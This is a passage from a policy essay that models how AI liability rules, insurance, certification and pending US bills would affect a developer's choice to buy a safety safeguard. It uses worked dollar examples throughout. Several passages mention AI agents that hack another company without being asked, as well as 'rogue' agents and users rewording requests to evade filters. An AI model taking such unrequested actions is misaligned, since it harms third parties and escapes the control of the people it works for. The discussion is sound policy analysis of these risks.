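| Safe harbor for publishing a $1 million safety plan | $1 million | $21 million | Only if its customers care enough |

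Notice-and-staydown does as well as strict liability here, but the firm may have a cheaper way to comply. Suppose a $2 million filter recognizes reported items and stops 90% of repeats. With the filter, the firm would pay $5 million a year in total, and adding the safeguard would save it only another $2.4 million. So it would buy only the filter and do nothing about the 70 incidents that aren't repeats.

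The filter is less attractive if users can get around it by rewording a request. If it stopped only 10% of repeats, the firm would pay $29 million with the filter and $26 million with the safeguard, so it would choose the safeguard. A staydown duty therefore does most to encourage broad safety work where simple matching works badly, as it often does with chatbots.

Negligence gives a firm a financial reason to adopt the safeguard at a lower recovery rate than strict liability does, because a careful firm owes nothing for the 20 incidents that remain. If 22% of victims recovered damages, a firm without the safeguard would pay $22 million under either rule. With the safeguard, it would pay $20 million under negligence and $24.4 million under strict liability.

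This advantage depends on courts deciding that reasonable care includes the safeguard, and on victims proving that the firm's carelessness caused their injuries. Since the safeguard stops 80% of incidents, each victim can argue that it would probably have stopped hers, even if nobody knows which incidents it would have stopped. If it stopped only 40%, no victim could show that, and a negligent firm might owe nothing even though the safeguard would prevent $40 million of harm for $20 million. Strict liability avoids this problem, but the firm would buy the 40% safeguard only if more than half of victims recovered damages.

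The share of victims who recover damages matters more than the choice between these two rules. If 10% did, neither rule would lead the developer to buy the safeguard unless courts awarded at least twice the victim's loss. The share is probably low for crimes that users plan in private chatbot conversations.

An ex ante duty doesn't depend on victims, but the fine has to be large or likely enough to justify the cost of a safeguard. If a regulator has a 10% chance of catching the firm in any year, the fine must be more than $200 million to justify a $20 million safeguard. SB 53, the law on advanced AI that California passed in 2025, has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so a developer would have to expect more than 20 maximum penalties a year to justify the same safeguard.

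A safe harbor for compliance can improve or weaken prevention. In the example, strict liability is enough to make the firm buy the safeguard. If the legislature then fully protected any firm that published a $1 million plan from liability, the firm would publish the plan and drop the safeguard.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

All these calculations assume the firm can pay what it owes. But even a very rich AI developer could not pay all the damages from a large enough disaster, as Shavell's argument for regulation implies.

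Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The risk costs society $1 billion a year on average, but it costs the developer's owners only $100 million. A $300 million measure that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $50 million to the developer, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Raising the damages wouldn't help, since the owners would already lose the whole company.

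Smaller developers have even less to lose, so a startup worth $1 billion would pay at most $500,000 a year to halve the same risk. Victims might also collect much less than a developer was worth before the disaster, because much of its value may be expected profits that would then disappear.

The difficulty of repairing some harms is a strong reason for ex ante duties. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) recommends timing a developer's duties according to whether anyone could repair the harm. Arnold would require more work to identify risks beforehand when harm is hard to contain, such as a disruption of the financial system. For harm that people can contain and correct, the law would encourage quick detection and repair. Complaints could reasonably play a role in this, as long as legislators don't rely on them to prevent disasters.

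Arnold also wants developers to be strictly liable when their systems help cause attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Criminals often can't pay for such harm, but a developer may not be able to either. Arnold therefore has good reason to recommend separate duties to test for dangerous abilities and build safeguards against misuse.

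### Insurance

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance for harm they couldn't pay for themselves. If insurers based premiums on risk, a developer would pay less when it became safer, so it would gain from preventing harm that exceeded its assets.

The $300 million measure would pay for itself only if the developer and its insurer together had $600 billion at stake. A developer worth $100 billion would therefore need $500 billion of coverage, a large share of the combined capital of all US property and casualty insurers.

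The US nuclear industry has a much smaller system, in which each operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance per site and the industry shares the cost of a larger accident through a pool of roughly $16 billion. The same coverage for the AI developer would make halving its risk worth only $8 million a year more.

Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual insurer that leading AI companies would own and fund to insure themselves. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Its members would have a reason to watch each other, since one company's accident would cost them all money.

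This arrangement could improve safety standards even if it couldn't pay for a catastrophe, because competitors may understand an AI developer's risks better than an ordinary insurer does. But if five developers worth $100 billion each pledged everything they owned, halving one member's risk of a $1 trillion disaster would save the group only $250 million a year. The $300 million measure wouldn't be worth its price to them either.

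Insurance can also reduce prevention if the insurer can't tell how careful a customer is. If the firm in the $20 million example bought full coverage at a fixed price, it would pay the same premium with or without the safeguard. The insurer would have to inspect the firm's safety work, as a regulator would, and would have the same difficulty judging a red team's effort.

### Punitive damages for near misses

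In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for punitive damages as another way to make developers take catastrophic risks seriously. These damages would apply when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay for both the injury and the larger risk it took.

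Suppose the weakness that could cause the $1 trillion disaster also causes three smaller accidents a year, each doing $10 million of harm. The part of the disaster's harm that the developer couldn't pay for has an expected cost of $900 million a year. Punitive damages of $300 million for each small accident would make the developer pay that amount. If the safety measure halved both the number of small accidents and the risk of disaster, it would save the developer $515 million a year, so the developer would be willing to spend $300 million on it.

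U.S. law is an obstacle to these punitive damages, which are 30 times the harm from each small accident. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. At nine times, the measure would save the developer only $200 million a year, which isn't enough. Punitive damages also generally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would allow them without either.

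This use of punitive damages depends on smaller accidents happening first. If a weakness stayed hidden until it killed thousands of people, there would be no earlier lawsuits in which to award them. A developer might also find it cheaper to prevent the small accidents than to remove the larger danger, for example by blocking the few commands that had caused trouble without fixing whatever led the system to issue them. The case for punitive damages is strongest when small and large accidents clearly have the same cause.

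### When one company trains the model and another sells it

Many harms involve at least two companies, a developer that trains an AI model and a business that pays to build products on it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how these companies divide the safety work. In one example, travel agencies serve customers with a developer's chatbot, which may give the customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking.

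The developer first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, N is the effective amount of safety data, b sets the cost of accidents from imperfect training, and β measures how quickly that cost falls as the data grows. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves that cost.

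Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive all the benefits of its work. Suppose $10 million of extra training would save five agencies $4 million each. If the developer can raise its fees by only 40% of what the agencies save, it would collect $8 million, so it won't do the training, even though the agencies would have saved $20 million.

The agencies tend to do more safety work than would maximize their combined profits, because a safer chatbot helps one agency take customers from another. This is not necessarily more than would be best for society, because the model counts accidents only through the reputational losses and penalties that firms suffer. Firms in the model therefore ignore any harm to bystanders that leads to neither.

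Making firms pay more for accidents has two opposing effects in this model. It raises b, so each accident prevented saves more money. But it also makes the product more expensive to sell, so firms sell less of it and have fewer accidents to prevent. The saving from a small increase in safety data is approximately

Sβb/N^(β+1)

where S is the number of sales. Liability increases b but reduces S.

Suppose customers use a product 100 million times a year and accidents cost the firm an average of 10 cents per use. Training that halved this cost would save $5 million a year. If liability doubled the cost to 20 cents per use and use fell to 80 million, the same training would save $8 million. If use fell to 40 million, it would save only $4 million, so the firm would have less reason to pay for it. In that case, liability would still reduce the total number of accidents, but partly by keeping people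 from using the product.

Minimum safety standards increase investment in Tsoy's model, although strict ones reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with only one developer and one business customer, weak standards could reduce safety. Tsoy doesn't find that effect, so it may depend on how a researcher models the market. Tsoy's results apply only to everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not to catastrophes.

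In the main version of the model, only the agencies pay for accidents. Tsoy reports that making the developer liable leads to similar results. One likely reason is that the developer can offset its liability by charging the agencies a higher fee.

That reasoning is less reassuring if the agencies are small and the developer is powerful. Arnold warns that large developers can use contracts to shift liability to customers who can't prevent the harm or pay for it, and recommends limiting those contracts. Arnold would also let victims recover their full losses from any responsible company, which could then seek a contribution from the others. In the example, a victim could still collect from the developer if the travel agency went bankrupt.

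Liability that covers only part of a problem can also push developers toward something worse. Arnold points out that if developers were liable for harm from stolen model weights but free to publish the weights, they might publish them to avoid that liability, and criminals would then have the same model without stealing it.

### Protection in exchange for certification

Several proposals would protect developers from liability if they submit to outside checks. This protection is worth only as much as the liability it removes. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the protection a "carrot" and ordinary tort liability a "stick".

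Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorize private organizations to check whether a developer met a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that passed would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. They could still face claims under consumer protection and civil rights law.

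Ball would certify the whole company instead of each model, because models can change almost weekly and an approval could quickly become outdated. He wants to encourage work such as monitoring for misuse, protecting models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and checking training data for security problems, most of it upfront prevention.

Whether a developer would join a voluntary system depends on how much liability it faces outside, so such a system works worst where victims have the most trouble suing. Suppose all 100 incidents in the $20 million example involve customer misuse, the standard includes the safeguard, and certification costs $2 million. Under strict liability with 30% of victims recovering, a developer outside the system would buy the safeguard and pay $26 million in total. Inside, it would pay $22 million, so it would join. If only 10% of victims recovered, it would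 stay outside without the safeguard and pay $10 million.

Certifiers might also lower their standards to compete for developers. If one required the $20 million safeguard and another accepted a $1 million plan, developers would prefer the second. Ball includes protections against this, but wants several certifiers so that people can discover which methods work. The government would need to know enough about AI safety to recognize a certifier whose standards were too low.

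SB 813, a 2025 California bill, took a similar approach. In its original form, private organizations approved by the state attorney general would have certified AI systems, giving developers a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage. This defense was broader than Ball's protection because it would also have covered injuries from the system's own mistakes. Developers usually have more control over those mistakes than over a customer's crimes, so the case for protecting them from liability for the mistakes is weaker.

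The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would give AI developers who make disclosures limited protection from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products. VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes the bargain as "transparency as the price of limited liability". If disclosure is the only condition, the firm in the example can qualify by publishing the facts, without adding the safeguard.

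Disclosure might still lead developers to prevent harm if customers use the information. A hospital may refuse to buy a diagnostic tool after reading its test results, and the developer would then have a commercial reason to improve it. This is more plausible when the customers are professionals than when they are members of the general public, and least plausible when the harm falls on bystanders.

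### Time to fix a violation

Under some AI laws, the authorities must notify a company of a violation and give it time to fix the problem before they can penalize it. This cure period makes an ex ante duty work more like notice-and-takedown, with a regulator making the complaint.

Suppose a law requires the $20 million-a-year safeguard but gives firms 60 days to install it after a warning. If the regulator takes three years to notice that a firm hasn't installed it, the firm can save $60 million and then comply without paying a fine. In that time, its product will cause 240 incidents that the safeguard would have prevented. Even a $1 billion fine wouldn't change the firm's decision if it was sure it would get a warning first.

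Texas's AI law gives companies 60 days to cure a violation and sets a maximum penalty of $200,000 for one that can't be cured. Even if the attorney general could collect that amount for every incident in the example, the safeguard would save the firm only $16 million. That figure overstates the law's incentive, because the law mostly targets intentional wrongdoing.

Cure periods make more sense for technical errors, such as publishing an incomplete report. They can also help a small company that misunderstood a new law. A legislature could keep those benefits and still give firms a reason to comply before they are warned. It could allow only one warning per company, or exclude violations that have already hurt somebody.

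### The bills in Congress

US politicians disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But few precedents define how careful a developer must be, or whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes harm. That uncertainty probably reduces the share of victims who recover damages, which weakens the incentive the administration is counting on.

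Some bills would make lawsuits easier. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

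Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley has said AI companies should be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. If courts found the firm reckless in only half the cases where it left out the $20 million safeguard, it would expect to pay $15 million, less than the safeguard's price, so it wouldn't buy it. A recklessness standard may also discourage a company from testing, because recklessness generally depends on what the company knew. At the same Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, which would avoid both problems.

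Other proposals are closer to negligence. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were also working on a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws. If Congress also overrode state liability law and set only a weak federal standard, it would recreate the safe harbor that rewards developers for publishing a plan.

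The most ambitious bills rely mainly on ex ante duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The last column of the table applies these bills to the $20 million safeguard.

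| Bill | Safety standard | Who tests the model | If the developer skips the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standard | Independent organizations | Probably nothing, unless the government considers the model dangerous enough to block |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organizations | Delay or refusal, if reviewers think the safeguard is necessary |
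| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | A blocked release or civil penalties if the standards include the safeguard, and damages for some injuries |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 draft that required large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks and follow them. Developers that didn't comply would have faced civil penalties and court orders, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A developer that promised a safeguard in its plan would have had to install it, but could have avoided the expense by not promising it. This is a good reason to have a minimum standard that developers don't write themselves.

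California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition including ARI (2026) argued that the government should set binding safety standards because companies can't be trusted to write their own rules.

Supporters of independent checks reply that a fixed standard would soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, favors "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real results, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Competition could help verifiers keep up with new technology. But the developers they check may also be their customers, so verifiers would need a stronger reason to find problems than to please the companies.

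The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give them an incentive to invest in safety that doesn't depend on lawsuits. Suppose a model would earn $100 million a month, and reviewers have a 10% chance of noticing that a safeguard is missing and delaying the release by three months. The developer would expect to lose $30 million by leaving the safeguard out, so it would buy it. But slow reviews would also cost careful developers money.

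The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That should cover an AI agent that hacks another company without being asked, but probably not a chatbot that helps a user commit fraud on request. If 60 of the 100 incidents were unintended actions and 30% of those victims recovered damages, the safeguard would save the developer only $14.4 million. The act would then rely on its safety standards to get the developer to buy the safeguard. Its liability rule could coexist with Ball's protection, since his plan shields developers from claims over customer misuse.

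*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an act that would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The emergency powers matter most for the $1 trillion disaster, because a government can stop a release even if the developer could pay for little of the damage afterward. They would still depend on evaluators recognizing the danger in time.

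None of the three bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest, but criticize its timetable. Its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect. In the example, 18 months without the safeguard would mean 120 avoidable incidents.
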